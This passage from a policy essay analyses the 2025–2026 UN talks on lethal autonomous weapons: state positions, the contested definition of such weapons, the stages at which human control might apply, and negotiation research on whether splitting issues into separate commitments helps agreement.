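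Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but said each state should decide the forms and methods of that control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) sets out Russia's reasons, including the weapons' greater precision and freedom from fatigue and stress.

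Russia's own list of suitable controls is close to what supporters of a treaty want, but it objects to other states prescribing them. The list includes limits on the types of target and on the area, time and scale of attack, as well as testing, operator training and a way to switch the weapon off. Two of the sample commitments for the rocket-launcher search, on sensing and execution, contain much the same measures.

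The United States objects mainly to a fixed standard of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes three arguments that American delegates repeat in Geneva. They say existing law already requires human judgment in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also argue that a fixed standard could put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it, and that commanders, operators and the officials who approve weapons remain accountable with or without one.

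The United States holds that the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system defending a base against a swarm of drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition circling over a city. This is a reasonable objection to a single standard, and it is very close to the premise of negotiating by stage, that different parts of a decision call for different rules. Instead of negotiating separate rules, however, the United States leaves the variation to military policy.

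In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Control depends on what a person was able to do, so an investigator could ask whether the operator understood the weapon and could have stopped it. Under the American wording, the investigator would ask how honestly and diligently the person acted. An officer who studied the evidence and then released a weapon that nobody could recall might well meet the American test but fail a test of human control. On this reading, a requirement for human control still applies during the execution stage, while a requirement for judgement and care could be met once the officer has authorized the attack.

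The wording in the Group's final text appears to be a compromise. The ICRC's August paper referred to a requirement of "human judgement and control". In September, delegates from several countries, including the United States and Brazil, said "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgment. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on this subject as a critical advance.

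Russia's conduct in Ukraine is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that existing law suffices. *No New Rules Needed* describes drones that Russian operators steer through a fibre-optic cable, which protects the link from jamming and lets the operator break off an attack at any moment. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, 120% more casualties than in the previous year. But these cases are also a problem for supporters of the human-control norm, because the operators controlled the weapons and used them to commit crimes that existing law already forbids and that a rule on human control would not have prevented.

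Much of the disagreement is about what existing law requires. If it already obliges people to make the essential judgments, as the United States maintains, writing that obligation into a treaty should burden states little. American officials reply that a treaty would turn a flexible duty into a fixed threshold. That reply does not apply to the rules the ICRC wants that go beyond existing law. For those, the question is whether the added protection justifies the military disadvantage.

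### The October vote and the Review Conference

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty went there first. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the parties to the CCW to move to negotiations, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier 156 states had supported a milder resolution. It asked the parties only to complete the Group's text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

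The vote was not binding. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, could start negotiations, but only by consensus. On 4 November the United States had submitted a paper favouring a non-binding document, which it said states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied on 13 November with a plan for a new protocol. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while drafting it, rather than hold another round of discussion first. Another proposal, in a conference document, would give the negotiators a year longer.

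| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

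None of these plans divided the work by stage. The United States came closest when it suggested, at the September meeting, forming subgroups on particular legal or technical questions. Switzerland had said it was open to a different division, combining legally binding parts with politically binding ones. That might let states write the least disputed limits into law and leave the others as political commitments.

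The decision adopted the number of days proposed by the United States and the 2028 date proposed by the protocol's supporters, but it left out the word "negotiate". The Group's previous task was only to collect elements for an instrument. It must now draft the instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements agreed in September.

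The Group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the parties will hold their annual meeting on 10–12 November. A single objection can still block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028. 日本時事新聞 reported that the parties at the conference could not agree even on their agenda or rules of procedure, which suggests how hard consensus has become.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports both reactions and names the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

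The number of states said to support a treaty depends on what one counts. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states that had at some time favoured a binding instrument, while its headline halfway through the conference was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Fewer states have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In September 2025 there were 42, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots put the number above 70, including 66 parties to the CCW.

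That last figure matters because any party can propose a protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and if a majority of the parties agree, currently 65 of 128, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots recommends this route, and Panama suggested exploring it in September. However, the 66 states have not promised to vote for such a conference, and calling one would not remove the veto entirely, because Article 8 provides for protocols to be adopted in the same way as the convention itself, which was adopted by consensus in 1980.

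Even a successful protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed outside it. Supporters of a treaty answer that waiting for those states lets them block any treaty. Stop Killer Robots wants willing governments to proceed without them.

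## Can the decision be divided into stages?

A stage-specific commitment works only if the parties agree where one stage ends and the next begins, and if that boundary does not change after they sign. Nobody has negotiated boundaries between sensing, targeting, authorization and execution. The closest precedent is the debate in the Group of Governmental Experts over how to define an autonomous weapon. Delegations had to decide whether identifying, selecting and engaging a target are separate acts, and how many of these a machine must perform before a weapon counts as autonomous.

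### How the definition changed

In 2019 the Group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was one of the essential characteristics of these weapons. Sari traces the wording through the Group's papers and shows that the conjunction was inconsistent. Draft articles that the United States and six other countries submitted in 2023 joined the three functions with "and" in the preamble and with "or" in the second article. In 2025 some delegations cited the 2019 conclusion to support "and", although it uses "or".

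The chair's text of August 2024 covered systems able to "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks". The last clause might have included some decision-support software. In November the chair removed that clause and changed the wording to "identify and/or select, and engage".

Delegations debated the November version on 3 March 2025, and the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025) records their reasons. Israel, like Singapore and South Korea, wanted a weapon to count only if it performed all three functions. The Israeli delegate gave the example of a homing missile. A person fires it towards a particular target, which it recognises by its signal and hits. Since the missile identifies and engages the target, the wording "and/or" would cover it, even though armies have used such missiles for decades and, in Israel's view, they raise no real issue of autonomy.

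Sierra Leone, which shared the concerns of Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland, wanted to keep the looser wording. If a weapon had to perform every function to meet the definition, a weapon that selected and attacked targets would fall outside it if people did the identifying. The ICRC objected to the stricter wording for the same reason.

In May 2025 the chair of the GGE on LAWS deleted "identify", leaving "select and engage", because he considered identifying a target to be part of selecting it. Many delegations welcomed the change because it seemed to leave fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and that merging them made it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from weapons the Group was not discussing. The word returned in the Group's December 2025 text, which described a system that can "identify, select, and engage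 a target". A new subparagraph explained that such a system still counts as autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The report that the Group adopted on 4 September 2026 kept the three verbs. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that paragraph 25 describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The words about killing are part of a separate dispute over whether the definition should mention lethality.

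The delegations never agreed what "identify" means. Sari finds at least five senses in the Group's records:

- noticing that something is there;
- confirming that an object is the one the weapon was sent to hit;
- matching an object against a stored profile;
- building that profile before launch;
- deciding that the object is a lawful target.

The ICRC's usage shows how easily the same act can be described by different verbs. In March 2025 it told the Group that "identifying" meant drawing up a general target profile or list, while "selecting" meant matching a particular person or object against it. By September 2025 the Group was discussing a definition proposed by the ICRC that included this matching in "identifying". The chair left that definition out of the December text, so the Group restored "identify" without saying what it covered.

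The United Kingdom and the ICRC already disagreed about the meaning of "select" in 2018. The United Kingdom argued that Phalanx, an automatic naval gun, detects targets within parameters set by its controller but does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. The ICRC's definition at the time counted searching, detecting and tracking as parts of selecting. A promise that only humans would select targets would therefore have restricted Phalanx under the ICRC's definition but not under the British interpretation.

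### What each wording covers

Suppose that either a person or a machine performs each of the three functions. That gives eight configurations (2 × 2 × 2).

| Identify | Select | Engage | Example | Wordings that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | Machine | A weapon searches an area and attacks what it finds | All three wordings |
| Person | Machine | Machine | Analysts label vehicles and a weapon chooses which to hit | "select and engage"; "identify and/or select, and engage" |
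| Machine | Person | Machine | A crew fires a homing missile at a ship it has chosen | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| Person | Person | Machine | A missile flies to coordinates that staff have chosen | None |
| Machine | Machine | Person | Software recommends a truck and a gun crew fires | None |
| Machine | Person | Person | Software flags vehicles, an officer picks one and a crew fires | None |
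| Person | Machine | Person | Analysts label vehicles, software ranks them and a crew fires | None |
| Person | Person | Person | An observer spots a truck and a crew shells it | None |

"Identify, select, and engage" covers one configuration, "select and engage" covers two, and "identify and/or select, and engage" covers three. The 2019 conclusion uses "or", so it would cover seven if read literally.

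Even these counts depend on how the wording is read. The ICRC told the Group that it understood "and/or" to require both selecting and engaging, which gives two configurations. Israel objected to the same words because it thought they covered a third. The May 2025 formula is also ambiguous. If selecting includes identifying, a weapon whose operators do all the identifying may not be fully selecting, and the formula could cover only one configuration.

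An army could easily take a weapon outside the rule under the narrowest wording. Suppose a weapon searches a district for rocket launchers and attacks them unaided. The army then adds a screen on which an operator taps to confirm that each detected object is a launcher. On paper a person now does the identifying, so the weapon no longer performs all three functions, though it still chooses which launcher to attack and attacks it. Under "select and engage", the rule would still cover this weapon, but the army could avoid that by having the operator tap to approve the launcher the weapon had already chosen. Under "and/or", the army would need people either to do both the identifying and the selecting or to fire the weapon themselves.

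The wider wording closes these gaps but also covers homing missiles. A crew that studies a ship, decides to sink it and fires a homing missile is in the same row of the table as an operator who taps "approve" every few seconds on trucks that software has picked. Choosing between "and" and "or" cannot separate the two cases, because they differ in how much the person decides.

All three wordings also require the machine itself to engage a target, so the definition excludes decision-support software. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments and disarmament, made the same point about an earlier draft.

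### Targets that a person has already chosen

When "identify" returned, some delegations feared that the definition now covered fire-and-forget missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch. In March 2026 the chair added an exclusion, and by June it applied whenever the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". The question became whether a person had already chosen the particular target, rather than which verbs the definition used.

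The exclusion, though easy to apply to one ship, is hard to apply to a group. On 31 August, at the start of the final session, the chair proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh warned that a specific group might be a broad category from which the weapon picked individual targets, whereas a group of specific targets would contain only those a person had determined. The chair answered that Bangladesh's wording made the word "group" superfluous.

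Norway gave the clearest account the next morning, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. It thought the exclusion should apply to an individual target, such as a vehicle with a known number plate, and to a single group whose members are together in space and time, such as a convoy of tanks on a particular road. Norway thought the exclusion should not apply to three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had named all three. It also did not consider "enemy vehicles" a specific group.

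Delegations also disagreed about how long a person's choice remains valid. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil wanted the exclusion to account for the circumstances when the weapon strikes. The chair therefore proposed requiring personnel to determine the target "and the moment of engagement".

Türkiye objected that this would make the exclusion harder to satisfy. The definition would now cover circling munitions and fire-and-forget missiles when the crew chose the target but the weapon determined when to strike. Pakistan welcomed the change for much the same reason, since it wanted to cover weapons released against a set of targets over an extended period. Nigeria feared that the addition would broaden the exclusion. Logically, Türkiye was right, because an extra condition means that fewer weapons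 qualify for the exclusion.

Singapore and India pointed out that nobody can fix in advance exactly when a missile will reach a moving target. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", the United States suggested "the timing of the attack", and Singapore suggested a duty to take the anticipated circumstances into account. On 3 September, the day before the Group adopted its report, the chair asked delegations to skip paragraph 25 in their reading because he was still working on it (United Nations transcript).

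In terms of stage-specific commitments, this dispute was about how long an authorization lasts. At noon, a commander may approve an attack on a truck parked in a field. If the truck is beside a school when the weapon arrives at three, the commander approved the attack under conditions that no longer exist.

### Four parts of checking a target

Sari thinks the Group should have asked which tasks people perform before activation and which the machine performs afterwards. He argues that selection happens throughout the targeting cycle and that people always do some of it. Even for a weapon that searches for targets on its own, someone has decided what kind of object it may attack, built the target profile and set how closely an object must match it. No realistic weapon therefore fully automates identification or selection, so a table that assigns each function to either a person or a machine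 is too simple.

He applies this to the legal duty to verify a target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Sari divides it into four components, which the search for rocket launchers can illustrate:

1. **Gathering information.** A drone films a truck under some trees.
2. **Assessing its reliability.** Analysts ask how old the video is and whether the truck could be a decoy.
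3. **Legal characterization.** They decide that a rocket launcher is a military objective.
4. **Individuation.** Just before firing, someone or something confirms that the object in the sights is the launcher they assessed.

The duty concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. Sari supports this with the text of Article 57, its drafting history, and several judgments and military manuals. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because of the kind of zone they took place in. Denmark's manual requires the army to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is already on an approved list.

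The four components are spread across the four stages. Information gathering happens mostly during sensing. Reliability and legal status are assessed during targeting, although the commander who gives the final approval checks legal status again. Individuation may happen only seconds before the weapon is fired, when execution has begun. An army that promised to "verify every target at the targeting stage" therefore could not finish the verification at that stage.

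Dividing the decision into stages is harder with an autonomous weapon. The weapon has not yet found its target when it is activated, so nobody can confirm at that point that a particular object is the right one. Sari concludes that the duty to verify the target continues after launch. So does the duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because both depend on what the target is and what is near it.

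Sari describes three ways commanders could meet these duties. The weapon could send its pictures back for a person to decide, which is slow. It could make the assessment itself, but Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot make the value judgments that proportionality requires. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian property might be harmed, which would make it much less useful in a town.

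### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines can share the work. Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, can be launched without anyone knowing where a target is. SPICE-250, a guided bomb, is more adaptable. In standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer lets users set the policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack something else, and has described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future feature. Sari therefore also considers a hypothetical use in which a similar weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

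| Component | Harpy | Weapon like SPICE-250, searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area; the weapon detects radar signals | People choose the area; the weapon's camera searches it |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon compares each signal with a library | People set the required confidence; the weapon compares each image with features it has learned |
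| Legal characterization | People decide before launch that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide before launch which categories are military objectives |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on one radar and dives at once | The weapon ranks what it finds, chooses a target and tracks it until impact |

The machine does more in the right-hand column, although the rows look alike. Harpy recognises its target by the signal of a hostile radar, which is also what makes the radar a target. The other weapon relies on shapes and textures that usually go with a self-propelled gun, and a tracked excavator may share some of them. It must also keep tracking the right vehicle between choosing it and hitting it. Sari adds that if the weapon adjusts its own target profiles as it learns, it begins to change the category that people approved.

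When Harpy finds a matching signal, the match is good evidence that the object is a hostile radar, but it doesn't show whether a family is sheltering next door. Harpy therefore handles individuation well but can't help assess civilian harm, so a commander has to make that assessment before launch from what is known about the whole area.

The SPICE-250 bomb shows that whether a weapon counts as autonomous can change after it has been built and sold. A bomb sent to a target the pilot has assigned would fall under the June exclusion, because a person has determined the specific target. If the manufacturer adds automatic selection and an air force permits it, the same bomb can become an autonomous weapon when its first target is missing. A treaty that classified weapons only once, at purchase, would not account for this change. Under a commitment about how weapons are used, the air force would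 have to check before each mission whether a person had chosen every object the bomb might hit.

### The ICRC's view of legal judgment

The ICRC holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this judgment to "machine processes". Since nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, the user must make the judgment before activation. The ICRC therefore treats every attack by such a weapon as starting at activation, and expects the user to be satisfied at that moment that each possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time during the operation, will be lawful. It proposes limits on targets, area and duration to make such a forecast possible.

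In his essay for the Lieber Institute, Sari objects that the ICRC cannot separate technical work from legal work as neatly as it wants. He says a machine that checks whether an image matches a profile to a set level of confidence is carrying out part of the duty to verify. He also says the ICRC contradicts itself, because it insists that attackers keep collecting and analysing information during an attack where feasible. If the attack starts at activation and nobody intervenes afterwards, only the machine can do this work. He argues that the ICRC's principle, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

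Sari is right about timing, because nobody can single out an object that hasn't been found. But this shows only that some of the work remains after launch. The ICRC could accept that a machine does the matching while denying that the matching is a legal judgment. This reply is fairly convincing for Harpy, because Sari himself says that the weapon's choice of a radar directly applies the operator's decision and calls for no separate judgment. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would make other weapons more like Harpy in this respect, because deciding the legal status of the category would nearly decide the status of each object in it.

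The reply fails when the legal answer depends on the surroundings. Whether the damage to an occupied farmhouse would be excessive depends on the particular truck being attacked and the yard it is in, so a profile cannot settle it in advance. The ICRC would respond by keeping the weapon away from farmhouses. Sari would let a machine make the judgment if it were good enough, but he does not think current machines are, so for now commanders would have to call in a person or have the weapon break off the attack. The two positions would permit similar weapons today. They will diverge if machines improve, because Sari objects to delegation on the grounds that machines are not competent enough, while the ICRC holds that a person must decide.

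The Group's drafts called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must make each assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it. The Lieber Institute essay urged the Group to adopt the second meaning.

Lawyers have not agreed when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, which makes even a simple stage-specific commitment such as "a commander approves each strike" ambiguous, because one launch may lead to several attacks. If "strike" means a launch, one approval could cover hours of searching for and attacking targets. If it means an attack on a particular object, the commitment rules out weapons that choose their own targets. A treaty would therefore have to specify which meaning applies.

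### Weapons spread across a network

In the examples so far, the sensor, the software and the explosive are all in one device. Armies increasingly connect separate devices, and the Group knew that its definition had to apply to these too. Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan wanted it to cover components that work together without being physically joined. Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which several delegations found obscure, and on 31 August the chair replaced it with "operate together", which he said meant the same thing.

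Sari doubts this in the *EJIL: Talk!* post. Under "functional integration", a component seemed to belong to the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may check it and any of several launchers may fire, and different devices may fill those roles next time. The combination that counts as the autonomous weapon can then change from strike to strike, and may be impossible to predict.

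An army hunting rocket launchers might make two strikes within ten minutes. In the first, a drone films a truck, a program at headquarters classifies it as a launcher, an analyst confirms the match and an artillery battery fires. In the second, a ground radar traces a salvo to its source and sends the location to a circling munition, which identifies the truck and dives into it. All the equipment belongs to one network, but a person checks the target only in the first strike. An inspector who examined the drone, the radar or the munition separately could not tell whether a person would check the target.

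The definition may also be too broad, because it depends on what the combination is capable of. A post on EJIL: Talk! warns that a sensor could count as part of a weapon merely because it might contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as they review new weapons. Australia told the Group that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon, but that distinction is hard to keep when the same program advises an officer in one strike and directs a munition in the next.

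Networks complicate rules about equipment more than rules about acts. The rule "A trained person confirms this vehicle before anything fires at it" has the same meaning whichever sensor found the vehicle, but it is harder to know who must do the confirming. If headquarters assumes that the battery will check the target and the battery assumes that headquarters already has, each can believe that the other has complied. A commitment for networked forces would need to name a person or post responsible for the check in every strike.

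Software can also remove the boundary between two stages. Many image-recognition programs locate and label an object in a single calculation, so sensing does not finish before targeting begins. For example, the output might be a box around a truck with the word "launcher" and a confidence score.

### Boundaries that are clear enough to use

Supporters of dividing the decision do not need every boundary to be sharp. They can tie commitments to events that leave little room for argument and avoid verbs such as "identify". Four look usable:

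- **Activation.** Someone orders the launch or switches the weapon on, at a time an army can record.
- **Choice of a specific target.** Norway's number plate and tank convoy give a workable test of whether a person chose the target beforehand, though loose groups remain difficult.
- **Use of force.** Sari finds no rival account in the Group of what engaging a target means. A treaty should still specify launch or impact, because the United Kingdom's comments on the "moment of engagement" showed that the two can come apart.
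- **Loss of the ability to abort.** Engineers can usually say when a weapon can no longer turn away.

Three of the four sample commitments for the rocket-launcher search pass this test with small changes. The targeting commitment should require a person to examine evidence about the specific vehicle being targeted within a stated time before impact. The authorization commitment should define a strike as an attack on one chosen target or one convoy. The execution commitment already refers to the point at which the weapon can still turn away.

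The sensing commitment is the weakest because it limits what automated sensors may "nominate", and a weapon that attacks what it finds nominates nothing. Negotiators could instead forbid the weapon to attack anything except vehicles inside the fixed area and period. That rule would be clearer, but it would limit execution rather than sensing, and it would no longer restrict software that nominates people for an officer to approve.

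The main drawback of relying on clear events is that they come late in the decision chain, while much of the work that armies are giving to AI comes early. A treaty based on these events would be easier to interpret, but it would leave more room for armies to shift their use of AI to stages the treaty doesn't limit.

The Group's record is also weaker evidence against stages than it first appears, because some of the confusion was probably bargaining. Delegations were deciding which weapons a future instrument would cover, so those with homing missiles or automatic guns had a reason to prefer verbs that excluded these weapons. But the same governments would bring the same interests to talks about stages, and could argue just as long over where targeting ends.

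A fairly cheap exercise could distinguish real confusion about the stages from bargaining. Officers and lawyers from a dozen countries, including opponents of a treaty, would receive the same written cases: Phalanx, a homing missile, Harpy, SPICE-250 with and without a second target, and two strikes by one network. Working separately, they would mark three events in each case: when a person last chose the specific target, when the attack began and when nobody could stop it. They would then mark where identification ended and selection began. If they agreed on the events but not on the line between identification and selection, negotiators could base commitments on the events. If they disagreed on the events too, even with no treaty text to defend, separate commitments for each stage would rest on boundaries that the parties do not share.

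## Does dividing an issue make agreement easier?

Even if governments agreed on where each stage begins and ends, Fisher's argument would still need evidence that people settle small issues more readily than large ones. Psychologists and economists have tested a similar idea since the 1970s, mostly by having volunteers negotiate several issues either one at a time or together. Most of these researchers measured joint gains, the total value of a deal to everyone in it. Fewer measured how often the parties reached a deal, which matters at least as much for talks that have yet to produce a binding rule.

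### One issue at a time or all together

In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three settle three issues, each with five possible outcomes. Some groups had to finish one issue before starting the next, while others discussed all three as a package. The groups that went issue by issue were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements.

The usual explanation is that settling one issue first prevents logrolling. Suppose one person cares most about the price of a contract and another about the delivery date. If they split the difference on price first, the person who cares about delivery has nothing left to offer for a better date, so they split the difference on the date too. Both end up worse off than if each had given way on the issue they cared about less.

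The damage depended on the groups' decision rule. Groups that went issue by issue under majority rule did significantly worse than all the others, including those that went issue by issue but needed unanimity. A likely reason is that two members can outvote the third on each issue without offering anything in return. *Group negotiation* (Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman, 1988), published a year earlier by the same researchers, found no support for its prediction that explicit agendas would lower a group's profits, but it also found that groups did better under unanimity than under majority rule. A sequential agenda may therefore do less harm under the CCW's consensus rule than in a body that votes.

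Weingart, Bennett and Brett examined whether groups reached agreement as well as how good their agreements were. Their 1993 paper, *The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation*, covers two studies of four-person groups. Groups that considered the issues simultaneously reached better deals and were also more likely to reach one, which is the opposite of what Fisher's argument predicts. The second study is somewhat more favorable to dividing issues, because groups with a cooperative outlook trusted each other more, argued less, and could overcome the limits of a sequential agenda.

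The later paper *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) pooled 42 samples covering 1,728 negotiations, almost all between two people. Negotiators who more often made offers covering several issues, or package offers, had higher joint gains (a correlation of 0.31), while those who made more single-issue offers had lower joint gains (−0.23). The negotiators chose which offers to make, so skilled negotiators might simply make more package offers. The evidence against single-issue offers is also weaker. After accounting for how much information people shared and how competitively they behaved, that correlation shrank to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant, while the one for package offers stayed at 0.31.

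Yao and colleagues also found that people who distrusted their counterparts made more package offers than people who trusted them. Negotiators who expect to be exploited will not say which issue matters most to them, but others can infer it from their offers. If a delegation keeps giving ground on search areas but never on abort switches, the others can tell that it cares more about the switches. This counts against the idea that distrustful governments should begin with small, separate agreements to build trust. They may need packages more than friendly governments do, because packages let them find trades without telling each other their priorities.

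### Four commitments and two states

Two hypothetical states, A and B, are considering one commitment at each stage of the decision to use force. The table shows what each state would gain or lose compared with no agreement.

| Commitment | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | −1 | +2 |
| Targeting | +4 | −1 |
| Authorization | +2 | +2 |
| Execution | −2 | +5 |
| All four | +3 | +8 |

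A might worry about B's targeting software, while B worries about weapons that nobody can recall. If they decide on each commitment separately, each side rejects any that would leave it worse off, so only the authorization commitment passes and each gains 2. If they decide on all four together, A gains 3 and B gains 8. A accepts the execution commitment, which lowers its payoff by 2, because it comes with the targeting commitment, which raises its payoff by 4.

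Four commitments allow 15 agreements, from a single commitment to all four. Nine of these leave both states better off, and only one of the nine is a single commitment. The states would still argue over which to adopt. B wants all four commitments. A would rather drop sensing, which gives (4, 6), and would like even better to keep only targeting and authorization, which gives (6, 1).

Suppose the execution commitment would reduce A's payoff by 8 instead of 2, perhaps because A expects jamming and would have to give up weapons it relies on. The full package now gives A −3, so A rejects it. The two states can still agree to the other three commitments together, which gives (5, 3). Both prefer this to the (2, 2) they would get from authorization alone. Negotiators therefore seldom have to choose between the full package and a single commitment. When a package fails, they can look for the commitment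 that made it unacceptable and keep the rest together.

### Finding the right combination

Real negotiators don't know everything about each other's payoffs. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) tested how well people find the right combination of items to trade when they have different amounts of information. A buyer and a seller could trade up to three items. A computer drew the buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item at random between 0 and 33, so about half the items were worth trading. Some pairs could make offers only on single items, while others could make offers on any combination. Some people knew only their own numbers, some also knew the total gain available from trading, and some knew everything.

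Being able to combine items made a difference to people who knew the total gain but not where it lay. Pairs who could combine items traded 72% of the items with only a small gain to share (8 points or less), compared with 54% for pairs who could not. The whole difference came from negotiations in which more than one item was worth trading.

In theory, a buyer who knows that the total gain is 20 points can ask for 10 of them on every combination of items, by offering 10 less than the combination is worth to the buyer. The seller keeps the rest of the gain, so the seller does best by accepting the combination with the largest total gain. They find the right deal without revealing their numbers. Single-item offers do not allow this, because neither side knows how the 20 points are spread across the items.

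People did not exploit this fully. They tended to start with offers on single items and turn to combinations later, which Bochet and colleagues warn against. After the first trade, neither side knows how much there is still to gain.

Two features of the experiment limit how well it applies to governments. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the total gain from limiting military AI, so delegations are probably most like the participants who knew only their own numbers, and combining items made no significant difference for them. Second, the pairs who could combine items could also trade them singly, so the result supports letting negotiators bundle what they like more than it supports requiring everything to pass together.

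Knowing more about the gains could even make agreement less likely. For items with a gain above 15 points, people who knew only their own numbers agreed 91% of the time, compared with 79% for those who knew everything. When people could see how much there was to divide, some held out for a bigger share and lost the deal.

### How many issues negotiators can handle

Packages become harder to think about as they grow, because four commitments can be combined into 15 different agreements and ten into 1,023. In interviews that Geiger and Hüffmeier reported in *"The more, the merrier" or "less is more"?* (2020), 46 business negotiators described how more issues made talks more complex but gave people more to concede. Sellers mostly saw advantages in adding issues, while buyers were less sure.

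Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake*, combined results from many experiments, covering 38,063 negotiations, to look for a threshold. Up to three issues, the number made no difference to joint gains. Beyond three, more issues went with lower joint gains, which suggests that each side had a harder time finding good trades. For complex talks, Warsitzka advises concentrating on three or four core issues (Leuphana University, *Negotiation Research*, 2022). Four stages would just fit that advice, although each stage contains many smaller disputes.

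Another finding by Warsitzka and colleagues bears more directly on Fisher's argument. In the 21,271 negotiations for which they had figures on failed talks, they found that the number of issues had no effect on how often people failed to agree, although shorter lists produced better deals in these exercises.

People also divide long lists of issues without being told to. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reports four experiments with 815 participants. People facing more issues sorted them into more and smaller groups. Issues that they could have traded against each other ended up in different groups, and the deals were worse. *Resolving the Complexity-Flexibility Dilemma in Multi-Issue Negotiations* (2025), which reports six experiments with 1,602 participants, finds that grouping helps if the issues worth trading against each other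 are in the same group and hurts if they are in different groups.

The invented states show how this could happen in Geneva. Suppose one working group takes sensing and targeting, and another takes authorization and execution. The first group adopts both its commitments, giving (3, 1). The second adopts only authorization, because B has nothing in that group to offer A in return for accepting the execution commitment. The total is (5, 3). If one group took targeting and execution instead, it would adopt both, and with authorization the total would be (4, 6). A does better under the first grouping, which follows the order of the decision chain, and B does better under the second, so a dispute over how to divide the working groups can be a dispute about the outcome.

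Experimenters have found a way to divide issues into manageable groups without losing the chance to trade across them. *Structuring success* (2026) reports two experiments in which people with many issues did better by sorting them into packages than by discussing everything at once, but only when every package stayed open until the final deal. Aalen University's *Mastering negotiation complexity* (2025) gives practical advice based on this research. Ingmar Geiger, a negotiation scholar at the university, recommends moving items between packages as talks proceed and avoiding partial agreements.

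Supporters of stage-by-stage talks want the partial agreements that Geiger advises against. A signed treaty on human approval, for example, would be a closed package. But people in a laboratory reach the final deal within minutes or hours, so they lose little by waiting for it. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than ten years, and governments seem to lose more by keeping every issue open. A government might reasonably take a smaller deal now over a better one that may never come.

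### Adding, removing and ordering issues

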